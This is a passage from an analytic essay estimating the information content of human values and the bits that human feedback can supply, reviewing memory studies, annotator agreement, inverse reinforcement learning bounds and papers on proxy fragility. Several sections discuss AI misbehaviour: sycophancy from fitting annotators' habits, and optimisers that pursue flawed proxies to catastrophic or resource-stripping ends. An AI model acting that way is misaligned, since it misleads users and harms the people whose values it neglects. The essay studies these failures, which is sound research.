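Someone reading 50 pages an hour, eight hours a day, would take 68 years to read the post's library. People have values without having read it, which suggests that the high estimate includes much that isn't part of any one person's values. A person's memory capacity gives a more direct limit on how much they learn after conception.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used people's scores on memory tests to estimate how much information they retain, without making assumptions about the brain's hardware. Participants read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, then answered questions minutes to days later. The questions were often true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would help. Comparing participants' scores with those of people who had never seen the material showed how much was memory and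 how much was guessing. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, summarises the result as very nearly two bits remembered per second, whatever the material.

Over 70 years this comes to between one and four billion bits. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on how much information separates one person from another, reproduces Landauer's figures. Reading gave 1.2 bits per second, or 1.8 × 10^9 bits in total, and pictures gave 2.3 bits per second, or 3.4 × 10^9 bits. These totals correspond to about sixteen waking hours a day. After allowing for forgetting, the central estimate was a net gain of 1.4 × 10^9 bits. A separate calculation based on the number of words people know gave 0.5 × 10^9 bits.

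Later work mostly agrees with Landauer's range of 10 to 14 bits per item. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, point out that a large study of adults' memory gave about 13.8 bits per item and a study of young children about 10.4. Hunter (1988), in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, criticised Landauer's original estimate. Landauer answered with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The distinction in that title is important here because a limit on what people do remember is enough to limit the values they have, even if their brains could hold far more.

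The estimate could still be too low. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure how much someone learns by learning to ride a bicycle. If most values are implicit, they might be more like that skill than like remembered sentences. The essay on individual differences also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who argues that the brain must learn from its whole stream of perceptions. It has about 10^14 synapses, or connections between neurons, to set in a life of only about 10^9 seconds, which requires around 10^5 constraints per second. If he is right, the memory tests detect only a small part of what people learn.

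A newer estimate gives a somewhat higher limit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people process about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing, perception and memory. The measure counts only differences that affect the outcome, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. At this rate, a person would process about 1.5 × 10^10 bits over the same lifetime of waking hours. That would limit how much a person learns about values only if such learning is subject to the same bottleneck, which the survey doesn't establish.

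Estimates based on the brain's wiring are far higher. Bar-Yam calculated that listing a brain's synapses and their strengths would take about 10^16 bits. He rejected this as an estimate of the person, partly because people lose something like a million neurons a day without obvious changes in behaviour. He instead allowed a generous 1,000 bits for each second of a lifetime's behaviour, which comes to 10^12 bits. He also estimated 10^10 bits from the genome and 10^8 from the length of text needed to describe a person, and settled on 10^10, give or take a factor of 100. This is close to the LessWrong range, but it covers everything a person does, including their gait and accent.

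Adding the functional genome to Landauer's highest total gives about 4 × 10^9 bits for one adult, or about 1.6 × 10^10 if Landauer's rate is replaced with 10 bits per second. The LessWrong post's high estimate is 500 times the larger sum. V is probably much smaller than either sum, because most of what people remember is not about what they value. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 41 million. Nearly all of this is word meanings, at 300 bits for each of 40,000 words, so it includes whatever separates "cruel" from "strict". But the calculation assumes the learner already has the 300 dimensions along which meanings differ, and a program without them would need more bits.

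### One person's values or everyone's?

The estimates above cover different sets of values. Respect for the dead might be part of a shared human core, while the choice between burial and cremation depends on culture, and one man's wish to have his ashes scattered at a football ground is individual. The genome bound fits the shared core best because it leaves out history. The memory estimate is for a single adult, so it includes cultural and individual values too.

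Some of the information in human values comes from culture, which the genome cannot supply. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* includes an objection to inferring simple values from a small genome, which is that a brain can learn complicated values from complicated experience even if its inborn reward signals are simple. A culture can also hold more information than any of its members remembers, because different people remember different things, so Landauer's ceiling applies to each person but not to the culture as a whole.

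Estimates of how much individuals add to this differ. Bar-Yam expected the features of human behaviour to be mostly specific to each individual, but the essay on individual differences argues that turning an average brain into a particular person would take far fewer bits than describing the average brain. Given a reference genome, Dynomight puts the DNA of any one person at less than 120 million bits, about 1% of the full amount. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in measured traits to genes, and the essay suggests that a kilobyte of scores for traits such as personality and intelligence would predict a good deal about someone. This is good evidence that people's broad dispositions are predictable, but weaker evidence that their particular choices are. A personality score can predict that a woman will be generous without predicting which of her children she would lend money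 to.

Small individual differences add up when the target is everyone's values. If each of 8 billion people differed from the core by only a kilobyte, recording all the differences would take about 6 × 10^13 bits, more than the post's whole library. A designer doesn't have to record them in advance, because a machine could hold the core and ask people for the rest. Someone still has to decide what the machine should do when people disagree, and that depends partly on how preferences vary across the population, which *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* describes as unknown.

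### How wide is the range?

The table lists the main figures in order of size. The rows for compressed text are calculated from the books in the post at Bar-Yam's rate of 1 bit per character.

| What the figure counts | Bits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A million lines of code | a few million | *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* |
| An adult's knowledge of their language | 1.25 × 10^7 | Mollica and Piantadosi |
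| Twenty books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, as compressed text | 6 × 10^7 | *Kolmogorov complexity of human values* |
| Text describing how a human being behaves | 10^8 | Bar-Yam |
| DNA that a person could not do without | 2.4 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9 | Dynomight, corrected |
| DNA conserved across mammals | 6.6 × 10^8 | Ponting |
| The same twenty books, or what parents know, as files | 8 × 10^8 | *Kolmogorov complexity of human values* |
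| What a person remembers after 70 years | 1.4 to 3.4 × 10^9 | Landauer |
| One copy of the whole genome | 6.2 × 10^9 | Dynomight |
| The human genome with crops and climate | 10^10 | *Kolmogorov complexity of human values* |
| 70 years at 10 bits per second | 1.5 × 10^10 | *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* |
| The reference library, as compressed text | 3 × 10^10 | *Kolmogorov complexity of human values* |
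| A lifetime of behaviour at 1,000 bits per second | 10^12 | Bar-Yam |
| The reference library with pictures, as files | 8 × 10^12 | *Kolmogorov complexity of human values* |

The first and last rows differ by about six orders of magnitude, and the LessWrong post's range covers four of them. That factor of 10,000 arises because the library has 500 times as many books as the zookeeper's shelf, pictures add another factor of ten, and rounding adds a factor of two. Little of it comes from measurement error. Most of the gap reflects disagreement about how many subjects a machine must know before it counts as knowing what people value, which better data on genomes or memory would not settle.

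The estimates based on what one human body carries are much closer together. A lifetime at 10 bits per second gives about 23 times as many bits as conserved DNA. If V means the values of one adult, and a short program can read them out of a brain, about 10^10 bits is a reasonable ceiling. Below that, there is only the conjecture about a million lines of code.

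## How many bits does human feedback supply?

Much of the feedback that people give to AI systems takes the form of comparisons, in which a person, the annotator, picks the better of two outputs. A comparison carries at most one bit, and it carries less if the annotator sometimes picks the output they would reject after more thought. Suppose they pick the right one with probability p, and the learner had no idea beforehand which it was. The comparison then carries

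1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits.

The channel capacity of a judgement is the greatest number of bits it can carry at a given error rate. An annotator who is always right supplies one bit per comparison, and one who guesses at random supplies none. At 90% accuracy a comparison carries 0.53 bits, so an error rate of one in ten removes almost half the information.

### What agreement between annotators implies

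Nobody has a list of right answers against which to measure p. It is easier to measure how often two annotators agree about the same pair. Suppose they agree 73% of the time. If we read that figure as the accuracy of one annotator, a comparison carries 0.16 bits. This reading treats the other annotator as infallible, though, and if both make independent errors at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

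p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73.

The solution is p = 0.84, which gives 0.36 bits, more than twice as much.

The true figure also depends on whether some pairs are harder than others. Suppose 46% of the pairs have an obvious winner and the other 54% are so close that people choose at random. Annotators again agree 73% of the time, since they always agree on the obvious pairs and agree half the time on the rest. If the learner can tell which pairs are which, the average is 0.46 bits per pair. If it can't, any given answer has a 46% chance of reflecting a real preference and is otherwise a coin toss, so the figure falls back to 0.16. The table gives the results for three rates of agreement.

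| Agreement rate | Bits if one annotator is always right | Bits if both are equally noisy on every pair | Bits if pairs are either obvious or toss-ups, and the learner knows which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

All of these figures assume that annotators err independently. If every annotator picks the longer output 84% of the time, whatever its quality, they also agree on 73% of pairs. Their answers then give the learner information about length, and about quality only if the two are correlated. Disagreement can also make feedback look less informative than it is. Two people who would never change their minds may disagree about 27% of pairs because they want different things, and each answer then carries a full bit about the person who gave it. The agreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

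An answer also supplies less information as the learner gets better at predicting it. If the learner is already 90% sure which output is better, and the annotator has the 84% accuracy calculated above, the answer adds only 0.14 bits on average. Large collections of comparisons probably contain many pairs like this, because it is easy to generate two outputs that differ in an obvious way.

Counting pairs can exaggerate the total too. An annotator who ranks four outputs produces six pairs, but there are only 24 possible orders, so the ranking holds at most 4.6 bits. If three annotators judge the same pair and the learner sees only the majority verdict, which is right 93% of the time, it receives 0.64 bits. Judging three different pairs once each would take the same work and supply up to 1.09 bits. Repeating judgements helps measure the error rate but is a slow way to learn what people prefer.

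### From one comparison to a total

The LessWrong post's low estimate for human values was 8 × 10^8 bits. A learner that started without relevant knowledge would need 2.2 billion comparisons to collect that much at 0.36 bits per comparison, or 5 billion at 0.16 bits. A million comparisons would supply between 160,000 and 360,000 bits, or 20 to 45 kilobytes. The low estimate is 2,200 to 5,000 times larger than that. The conjecture about a million lines of code came to a few million bits, which is about ten times what a million comparisons would supply.

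An annotator who judges one pair a minute for 2,000 hours a year makes 120,000 comparisons, which carry between 19,000 and 44,000 bits. Collecting 8 × 10^8 bits would take 18,000 such annotators working for a year at the higher rate, or 42,000 at the lower one. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, a person would process about 7 × 10^7 bits over 2,000 hours. A comparison that takes a minute and yields 0.36 bits uses about 1/1,650 of that capacity. Almost none of the result of the annotator's reading and thinking, which take most of the effort, reaches the learner.

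People supply far more bits by writing example answers than by making comparisons. By Bar-Yam's rule of 1 bit per character, a 200-word answer that shows the model what it should have said contains about 1,200 bits. Someone who writes 500 words an hour supplies 50 bits a minute, well over a hundred times the rate for comparisons.

| What a person does for 2,000 hours | Bits per year | Years of work for 8 × 10^8 bits |
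|---|---|---|
| Compares one pair a minute, at 0.16 bits each | 19,000 | 42,000 |
| Compares one pair a minute, at 0.36 bits each | 44,000 | 18,000 |
| Writes 500 words an hour, at 1 bit per character | 6 million | 130 |
| Works at 10 bits per second throughout | 72 million | 11 |

The shortfall therefore depends heavily on the channel, and the range in the last column is nearly as wide as the range of estimates for values themselves. The figures for writing are generous because they count every bit of the text, including the bits that determine which of two synonyms the writer chose. If only one bit in a hundred reflects what the writer values, a year's writing supplies 60,000 useful bits, which is not much more than comparisons supply. Nobody seems to have measured this fraction, and it probably varies a lot. It would be lower for a recipe than for a letter explaining why the writer has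 decided to leave a job.

A demonstration and a comparison also give different kinds of information. A written demonstration rules out an enormous number of alternatives, but the learner can't tell whether the writer rejected them or never thought of them. A comparison rules out very little, but it includes an answer that a person considered and thought worse.

People can also state their values outright. A statement of 20,000 words would hold about 120,000 bits, as many as 330,000 comparisons supply at the higher rate. The EU's AI Act holds 430,000 bits, equivalent to 1.2 million comparisons. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, has a model judge outputs against written principles, so that its judgements replace many of the human ones. The model can produce millions of judgements, but processing a message cannot add information about the person who sent it, so whatever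 the judgements contain beyond the principles was already in the model.

### Does a limit on each label limit the total?

The totals so far have grown with the number of answers, but Cao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Bottleneck* that past a certain point more answers do not help, because the person giving the feedback is a channel of limited capacity.

The model has two stages. A person has a latent target U, which is what they truly want in a context S. They form an internal judgement H about it, then express that judgement as an observable label Y, such as a click on the better output. Each stage can lose information. Someone may not notice that an answer is subtly wrong, or may notice but have only two buttons to press. Cao assigns a capacity to each stage and defines the capacity C of the whole process as the smaller of the two, averaged over contexts. The second stage cannot recover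 information lost in the first, so the label carries at most C bits about U.

The argument then supposes that U is one of M possibilities, all equally likely, and that each has an action that suits it and none of the others. The learner sees the label and picks an action. Before the label arrives, it is uncertain by log2(M) bits, and the label removes at most C of them. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the remaining uncertainty into a minimum chance of error:

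chance of a wrong choice ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log2(M).

The extra 1 allows for up to one bit of uncertainty about whether the choice was right. With 1,024 possible targets and a one-bit label, the learner chooses wrongly at least 80% of the time. Cao multiplies the minimum error rate by the smallest loss a wrong choice can cause to get a lower bound on the learner's expected loss.

The number of labels, m, does not appear in the formula. Cao concludes that more samples alone cannot lower the risk below this minimum if the complexity of the values and the capacity of the channel are fixed. Getting below it would require the capacity to grow in proportion to log2(M).

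However, m is missing because the learner in the theorem sees only one label before it acts. In the paper's analysis of a whole dataset, each label has a newly drawn target, so earlier labels help the learner interpret new ones but don't reveal the next target. Similarly, a million earlier orders can teach a waiter what most people mean by "something light", but not whether a new customer who asks for it eats fish.

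The conclusion changes if the same values stand behind every label. Suppose one person has a fixed V of K bits, and the learner sees m of this person's answers before acting. If the answers depend only on V and the question, apart from independent noise, together they carry up to mC bits about V, and the inequality becomes

chance of a wrong choice ≥ 1 − (mC + 1) / K.

The minimum falls with every label and reaches zero when m is (K − 1)/C. In the example with 1,024 targets and one-bit labels, it reaches zero after nine labels, and ten well-chosen questions with error-free answers identify the target. For a V of 8 × 10^8 bits and labels of 0.36 bits, it reaches zero after 2.2 billion labels, the same number as before. The corrected bound is therefore a version of the counting argument and gives no additional reason for pessimism about learning from labels.

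Cao pairs this minimum with an upper limit on the learner's loss, which has the same problem. The limit comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. The bound depends on how far training has moved the learner from its starting beliefs, divided by the number of examples, m. Cao lets this movement grow in proportion to m, which is appropriate if each label concerns a new target. With labels of 0.36 bits, the permitted gap then never falls below about 0.35, where 1 is the worst possible loss. But a learner cannot acquire more than K bits about a fixed V. If it also absorbs only limited noise from the labels, the permitted gap shrinks with the square root of m.

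Most real feedback lies somewhere between the two cases. Answers from many people can be pooled to learn the values they share, and every label helps with those. Information about what only one person wants has to come from that person, and a machine that has just met them is in the waiter's position. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much of V is shared, and the previous section's estimates of individual differences were too uncertain to settle that.

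One of Cao's observations still holds under the changed assumption. A learner gets two kinds of information from its labels, some about the person's values and some about the labels themselves, such as annotators' habits and mistakes. The information about values is limited, so a learner that has absorbed all of it and keeps improving its fit to the training labels must be learning the second kind. Cao suggests that this helps explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. This is plausible but untested, since the paper doesn't measure any capacities and lists doing so as a priority for future work.

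### Answers that are reliably wrong

Noise is easier to handle than bias, because independent mistakes average out. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, studies feedback that is biased in one direction on some questions. People's comparisons are systematically skewed in a fraction h of the contexts in which a machine must act, called the "hard" contexts, and are coin tosses in the rest. Two possible worlds differ only in which action is better in the hard contexts. The learner has n questions to work out which world it is in, and it loses an amount s if it guesses wrong.

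In the first world, people pick the truly better action in hard contexts with probability 1/2 + b. In the second, they pick it with probability 1/2 − b. Gaikwad derives a minimum for the learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds:

expected loss ≥ (s/4) × exp(−n h κ),

where κ is about 8b² when the bias is small. If 1% of contexts are hard and b is 0.1, so that people are right 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other, the minimum falls below 1% of s after about 4,000 questions. On this account rare and weakly informative contexts need a lot of questions, but a learner that asks enough of them will get there.

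The derivation assumes the learner can see whether people picked the better action, but the learner sees only which action they picked. Suppose 60% of people prefer the confident answer to the cautious one on a set of medical questions. People are right 60% of the time if the confident answer is better and 40% of the time if the cautious one is. Either way, 60% of the votes go to the confident answer, so the votes carry no information about which answer is better, however many the learner collects. With two possible actions, the learner loses at least half of s in one of these cases, whatever it does.

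Gaikwad proposes a "calibration oracle", which flags the hard contexts so that the learner can direct its questions there and take a majority vote. This remedy fails for the same reason. In the medical example, the learner would know that people's judgement was skewed on these questions, but it would collect the same 60% majority and still not know whether to trust or reverse it.

The formula does hold if people are equally reliable in both worlds. If they pick the better answer 60% of the time, whichever answer that is, the votes differ between the worlds and the analysis describes ordinary noisy feedback about rare situations. About 230 votes on flagged questions would then reduce the expected loss to 1% of s, whereas without the flag people might have to judge 23,000 questions to get 230 useful votes.

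The biased case is missing a single bit. More of the same votes can't provide it, since a channel with a high capacity for conveying what people click on can have none for conveying a particular fact about what they want. A small amount of a different kind of evidence could supply it, such as a panel of doctors checking a few dozen of the flagged answers. Gaikwad mentions comparisons like this, settled by more careful judges, as a way to estimate the bias. This only works if someone has noticed that medical questions need checking and has better judges available. Calculations of bits per comparison account for neither requirement, which is a serious limitation.

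Optimisation may make such errors matter more. Gaikwad considers a process that weights contexts by an exponential function of a learned score. If hard contexts make up 1% of the total and score one point higher than the rest, a selection strength of 4 raises their share to 36%. The share grows only if the score tends to be higher in hard contexts. Gaikwad assumes that biased feedback will have this effect, but it could also lower the score there. The paper describes simulations to test the prediction but reports no results.

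### The figure of 20 billion demonstrations

The requirement is much larger for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes people's behaviour and infers the rewards they are pursuing. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* estimates that a learner would need at least 20 billion demonstrations if human values had 1,000 dimensions, and about 200 times fewer if they had ten. The post concludes that values can be learned only because evolution limited human motivation to a small number of narrow channels. Its author claims to be confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

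Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove the formula in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of k known features. For a driver, the features might include whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The learner knows the features but not the weights. It watches an expert give m complete demonstrations, called trajectories, averages each feature over them, and looks for a way of acting that produces nearly the same averages. If it finds one, it will earn nearly the same reward as the expert whatever the weights are, so it never needs to discover them.

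Future rewards count for less than present ones, by a factor γ for each step. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. For the learner's total reward to be within ε of the expert's, with a failure probability of at most δ, Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, a thousand features require 21 billion demonstrations and ten features require 120 million, a ratio of 177. With γ = 0.9, both counts are a hundred times smaller.

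The theorem shows how many demonstrations are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer, so the post is wrong to treat the figure as the number needed. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a similar guarantee for a different algorithm without the factor k outside the logarithm. They believe that this part of their analysis also applies to the original algorithm. Abbeel and Ng require the combined error over all the features to be small, which becomes harder as features are added. But the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. Estimating each feature accurately is therefore enough, and the number of demonstrations needed for that grows only with the logarithm of k.

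Syed and Schapire's version divides the tolerance by three to leave room for other errors. If we ignore those errors and keep the post's other settings, a thousand features need 190 million demonstrations and ten features need 108 million. The advantage of having few dimensions falls from a factor of 177 to about 1.8.

The tolerance is also much stricter than the post suggests. The post describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε is measured on the total reward, which can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. An ε of 0.1 is then only 0.1% of the maximum. If the learner may fall short by 10% of the maximum, ε is 10, and the requirement for a thousand features falls from 21 billion to 2.1 million by the original formula. The newer formula gives 19,000.

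| Formula and tolerance, for γ = 0.99 | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, within 0.1% of the maximum reward | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Syed and Schapire, within 0.1% | 108 million | 190 million |
| Abbeel and Ng, within 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, within 10% | 10,800 | 19,000 |

These corrections remove most of the numerical support for the post's argument, though human values may still have few dimensions. The calculation also doesn't estimate K(V). A thousand weights of 10 bits each come to 10,000 bits, which is tiny compared with any of the estimates in the previous section. As with the surviving dog, the definitions of the features probably take more bits than the weights, and the theorem assumes that the learner already has these definitions. It also assumes that the learner can compute the best way of acting for any set of weights,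 which nobody can do for the world as a whole.

The post proposes a test that would be easy to run. If preferences have about ten dimensions, a model that predicts people's comparisons should improve quickly at first and level off after roughly 150 of them. This result would show that the answers to those questions depend on few dimensions, given the features the model started with. Questions of a new type might depend on other dimensions.

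### Choosing what to ask

The totals for comparisons assumed that each answer supplies as much information as it can, which happens only if the questions are well chosen. Suppose a person has a limit somewhere on a scale of 1,024 steps, such as the amount of risk they would accept for a given reward. They say yes to anything at or below the limit and no to anything above it. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range finds the limit in ten questions, at one bit each. If it picks steps at random, it has to ask about both the limit and the step just above it, which takes about 1,500 questions on average. Each answer then supplies less than a hundredth of a bit on average, even though the person never makes a mistake.

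With errors in the answers, each one supplies at most 0.36 bits however well the question is chosen, so the careful questioner needs at least 28 questions. For the same reason, the 2.2 billion comparisons are a minimum for that estimate, and a learner asking badly chosen questions would need many more. Good questions are also harder to find for values in general than for a single limit, because the learner has to know which distinctions it is uncertain about. In Arbital's example, nobody has thought to ask about the untested ones.

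Asking also takes up people's time and delays whatever the machine was going to do. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies when a machine should ask, using a deliberately simple problem. The machine has N options, each of which produces one of two outcomes with an unknown probability. Each option also has an unknown number measuring how much a person prefers one outcome to the other. The machine can try an option and see the outcome, or ask the person about the option. Each question lowers the machine's score by one point, and the machine never sees its score.

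Several obvious strategies do badly. A machine that asks at regular intervals never stops losing points. If it asks once every 1,000 rounds, it loses at least 1,000 points over a million rounds, and its average loss never falls to zero. A machine that gathers information for a fixed period and then acts on it may still pick the wrong option, however long the period, and it then repeats the mistake in every later round. Jeon and Van Roy compare this second strategy to current practice, in which developers collect feedback in a training phase and then deploy the system.

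Thompson sampling, a widely used method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, also fails. Asking loses a point while the other actions never score below zero, so asking is never the best action and the machine never asks. It can therefore learn everything about the outcomes without learning anything about what the person wants. Jeon and Van Roy report that information-directed sampling, which weighs an action's expected loss of reward against the information it is expected to provide, does better. The total loss still grows, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

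The person's preferences in this problem are arbitrary real numbers, and specifying one exactly would take infinitely many bits. Each answer gives a finite amount of information, so the machine can never learn the preferences completely, but it can come as close as anyone likes to the best average score. It has to learn about each option separately because the preferences are independent, so an answer about one gives no information about the others. Human preferences are presumably more connected. Someone who objects to being lied to by a doctor will probably object to being lied to by a bank, and a learner with this connection built in could use one answer for both.

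## Would an approximate or smaller target be enough?

A million comparisons carry a few hundred thousand bits at most, and nearly every estimate of K(V) is larger. The gap would matter less if a machine could do well with a proxy, meaning a learned value function that agrees with V only in part, or if people could give the machine a smaller target than V. Whether either would be enough depends largely on what the missing bits contribute to V.

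### Is nearly right good enough?

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the best-known argument that an approximate or smaller target would not be enough. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want to feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had, and arrange to have that feeling forever. Each mind lacks only one component of human value, but Yudkowsky thinks the future it would produce is worth almost nothing. He claims that some single omissions would destroy all value, but not that every omission would.

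Boredom is useful, but Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not feel it, because an efficient agent explores only as much as is worthwhile and then repeats the best option it has found. He considers the human taste for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution. Some commenters objected that an agent can optimise one function relentlessly only if it has a lasting and overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Another compared V to the 8,000-part evaluation function of the chess computer Deep Blue, and argued that an engineer could throw away all the parts and build a replacement knowing only that the aim was to win at chess. The reply was that a Deep Blue that cared about the 8,000 parts for their own sake would not accept the replacement, and people do seem to care about friendship and freedom for their own sake.

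The writer who estimated V from shelves of books took the opposite view to Yudkowsky, arguing that a machine with 99.9% of V right would give people a survivable future that they could go on to improve. This assumes that the errors are not in the fundamentals and that the machine is cautious enough not to transform society while its model of people is still poor. The writer reasoned that in parenting or medicine a few errors are quickly fatal, but most of the content is about secondary matters. Bad parents mostly make one of a few well-known mistakes, and probably agree with good parents about nine-tenths of what a parenting book contains.

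The condition about fundamentals is demanding. Suppose V consists of a million rules, of which 10,000 are essential, and a learner gets 99.9% of the rules right. If its errors fall at random, a thousand rules are wrong and about ten of them are essential. The learner must therefore be more accurate on the essential rules than on the rest, and people can help by concentrating their feedback on them. The condition about caution is more central to the dispute, because Yudkowsky has in mind a machine that optimises as hard as it can.

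A learner that doesn't recover V exactly ends up with a different function that fits its evidence, and the harm depends on where that function disagrees with V. The telephone-number comparison, in which nine correct digits out of ten reach a stranger, can therefore mislead. Changing one bit of the shortest program for V could turn it into nonsense, like a damaged compressed file, because the program has no redundancy, but a learner's errors don't come from changing bits in that program.

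Whether an approximate target is enough also depends on what the machine is compared with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theorists usually compare a machine with the best possible one, although a worse machine can still do a lot of good. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the machine. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, which the definition takes from the probability distribution with the shortest description. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the baseline value, while a machine that undoes most of what people have achieved ends up near the orthogonal value, which is far lower. In these terms, Yudkowsky claims that some small omissions from the target would bring a powerful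 machine close to the orthogonal value.

Other small errors clearly would not be catastrophic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is misaligned by the usual definition, but the arguments that misaligned machines would disempower humanity require a much stronger kind of misalignment.

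### Proxies with one bad error

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask when a proxy can pass a strict test and still lead to disaster. Let f be the human value function over possible states of the world and g the machine's. Researchers train the machine until g passes a test of similarity to f, such as disagreeing with f on at most a fraction β of states, and then let the machine optimise the world for g. They define an optimiser as any process that concentrates probability on the states with the highest g as its power grows without limit. The proxy g is catastrophic if every optimiser that pursues it eventually lowers the expected value of f to that of the worst state. It is η-catastrophic if every such optimiser eventually lowers the expected value to η or below.

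Suppose X is finite, all values lie between 0 and 1, and people value some states more than others but consider none perfect. Theorem 4.1 of the paper shows that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. The proof uses a copy of f that differs only in giving the worst state a value of 1. This copy passes if β is at least 1/|X|, and every sufficiently powerful optimiser using it heads for the worst state. If β is less than 1/|X|, only f itself passes.

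Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction that has two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Configuration | Human value | Value under a catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four configurations, so it passes any test that allows an error rate of 25%. With 30 switches there are about a billion configurations, and the researchers would have to rule out an error rate of one in a billion, which they could not do by checking configurations at random. Railway engineers instead forbid whole classes of conflicting routes with a few rules. They can do this because crashes have something in common.

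The test can be looser if people value some states as perfect, and the machine is easier to specify when there are many such states. Theorem 4.2 covers this case, provided f takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy must then get every perfect state wrong, because otherwise some optimiser could choose one, and it must also overvalue the worst state. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, the proxy must make at least 101 errors, so a test that allows a 10% error rate will exclude it.

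The continuous version has no such safe threshold. The state of the world is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and a proxy g passes the test if it differs from human value f by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. For any f, and however small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy still passes. It follows f closely almost everywhere but has a thin spike that reaches the maximum at the point people like least. Narrowing the spike can make the proxy arbitrarily hard to detect. A test that always included the worst point would exclude this proxy, but others would remain that could bring human value arbitrarily close to the minimum.

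Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they don't consider the proxy with the spike particularly natural. To produce it, training would have to get almost everything right and err only in the worst possible place. The theorems therefore don't show how likely such an outcome is, which depends on how training chooses among the proxies that pass.

### How likely is the exceptional proxy?

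A simplicity prior gives a rough answer. The proxy "same as f, except that state y scores 1" takes more bits to describe than the true f. It needs log2|X| extra bits to say which state y is, plus a constant number c for the words "same as f, except". For the junction with 30 switches, log2|X| is 30, so each such proxy has about a billionth of the weight of f, reduced further by a factor of 2^c. But there are about a billion such proxies, one for each configuration, so together they have 2^−c times the weight of f. If c is 10, that is about one part in a thousand, for a junction of any size.

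Random checks barely change the ratio. f passes a million checks of different configurations, and so do 99.9% of the one-exception proxies. Only some exceptions would be disastrous, though. If 1% of configurations involve a crash, the dangerous proxies have about a hundred-thousandth of the weight of f. An ideal learner would also give some extra weight to the exact proxy in Theorem 4.1, because "the state that f ranks lowest" is a short description of y, and a program with enough time can find that state by going through all of them.

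The value of c is a guess. Cross and colleagues note that trained machine-learning models seem to favour simple functions, but that the choice of universal computer can make the weight of any function as large or small as one likes. On a computer that needs long programs to describe exceptions, c might be 100, and the risk would be negligible. The calculation shows only that a large number of states doesn't by itself make a bad exception improbable.

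The risk also depends on how the learner uses its hypotheses. If it picks one proxy at random according to weight and optimises it, the chance of disaster is the combined weight of the dangerous proxies. If it instead averages all the proxies by weight, each crash keeps a value close to zero, because only about a trillionth of the total weight supports any particular exception. This protection depends on values being capped at 1, since a proxy that could give a crash a value of a trillion trillion would dominate the average despite its tiny weight.

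The calculation also assumes that the learner has nearly finished learning. Until the evidence reaches about K bits, many functions shorter than f can fit it, and under a simplicity prior they outweigh f. A learner with only a million comparisons would be in this position unless it started with knowledge that supplied the missing bits. Its errors would come from functions that are too simple, and would probably affect far more than one state in a billion.

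### Missing attributes and wrong trade-offs

A target can be too simple because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by L attributes that people care about and gives a robot a proxy that includes only J of them. The paper's first theorem shows that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot moves resources from the missing attributes to the ones in the proxy. By the same logic, a hospital manager judged only on the number of operations and the waiting time would cut infection control to the legal minimum.

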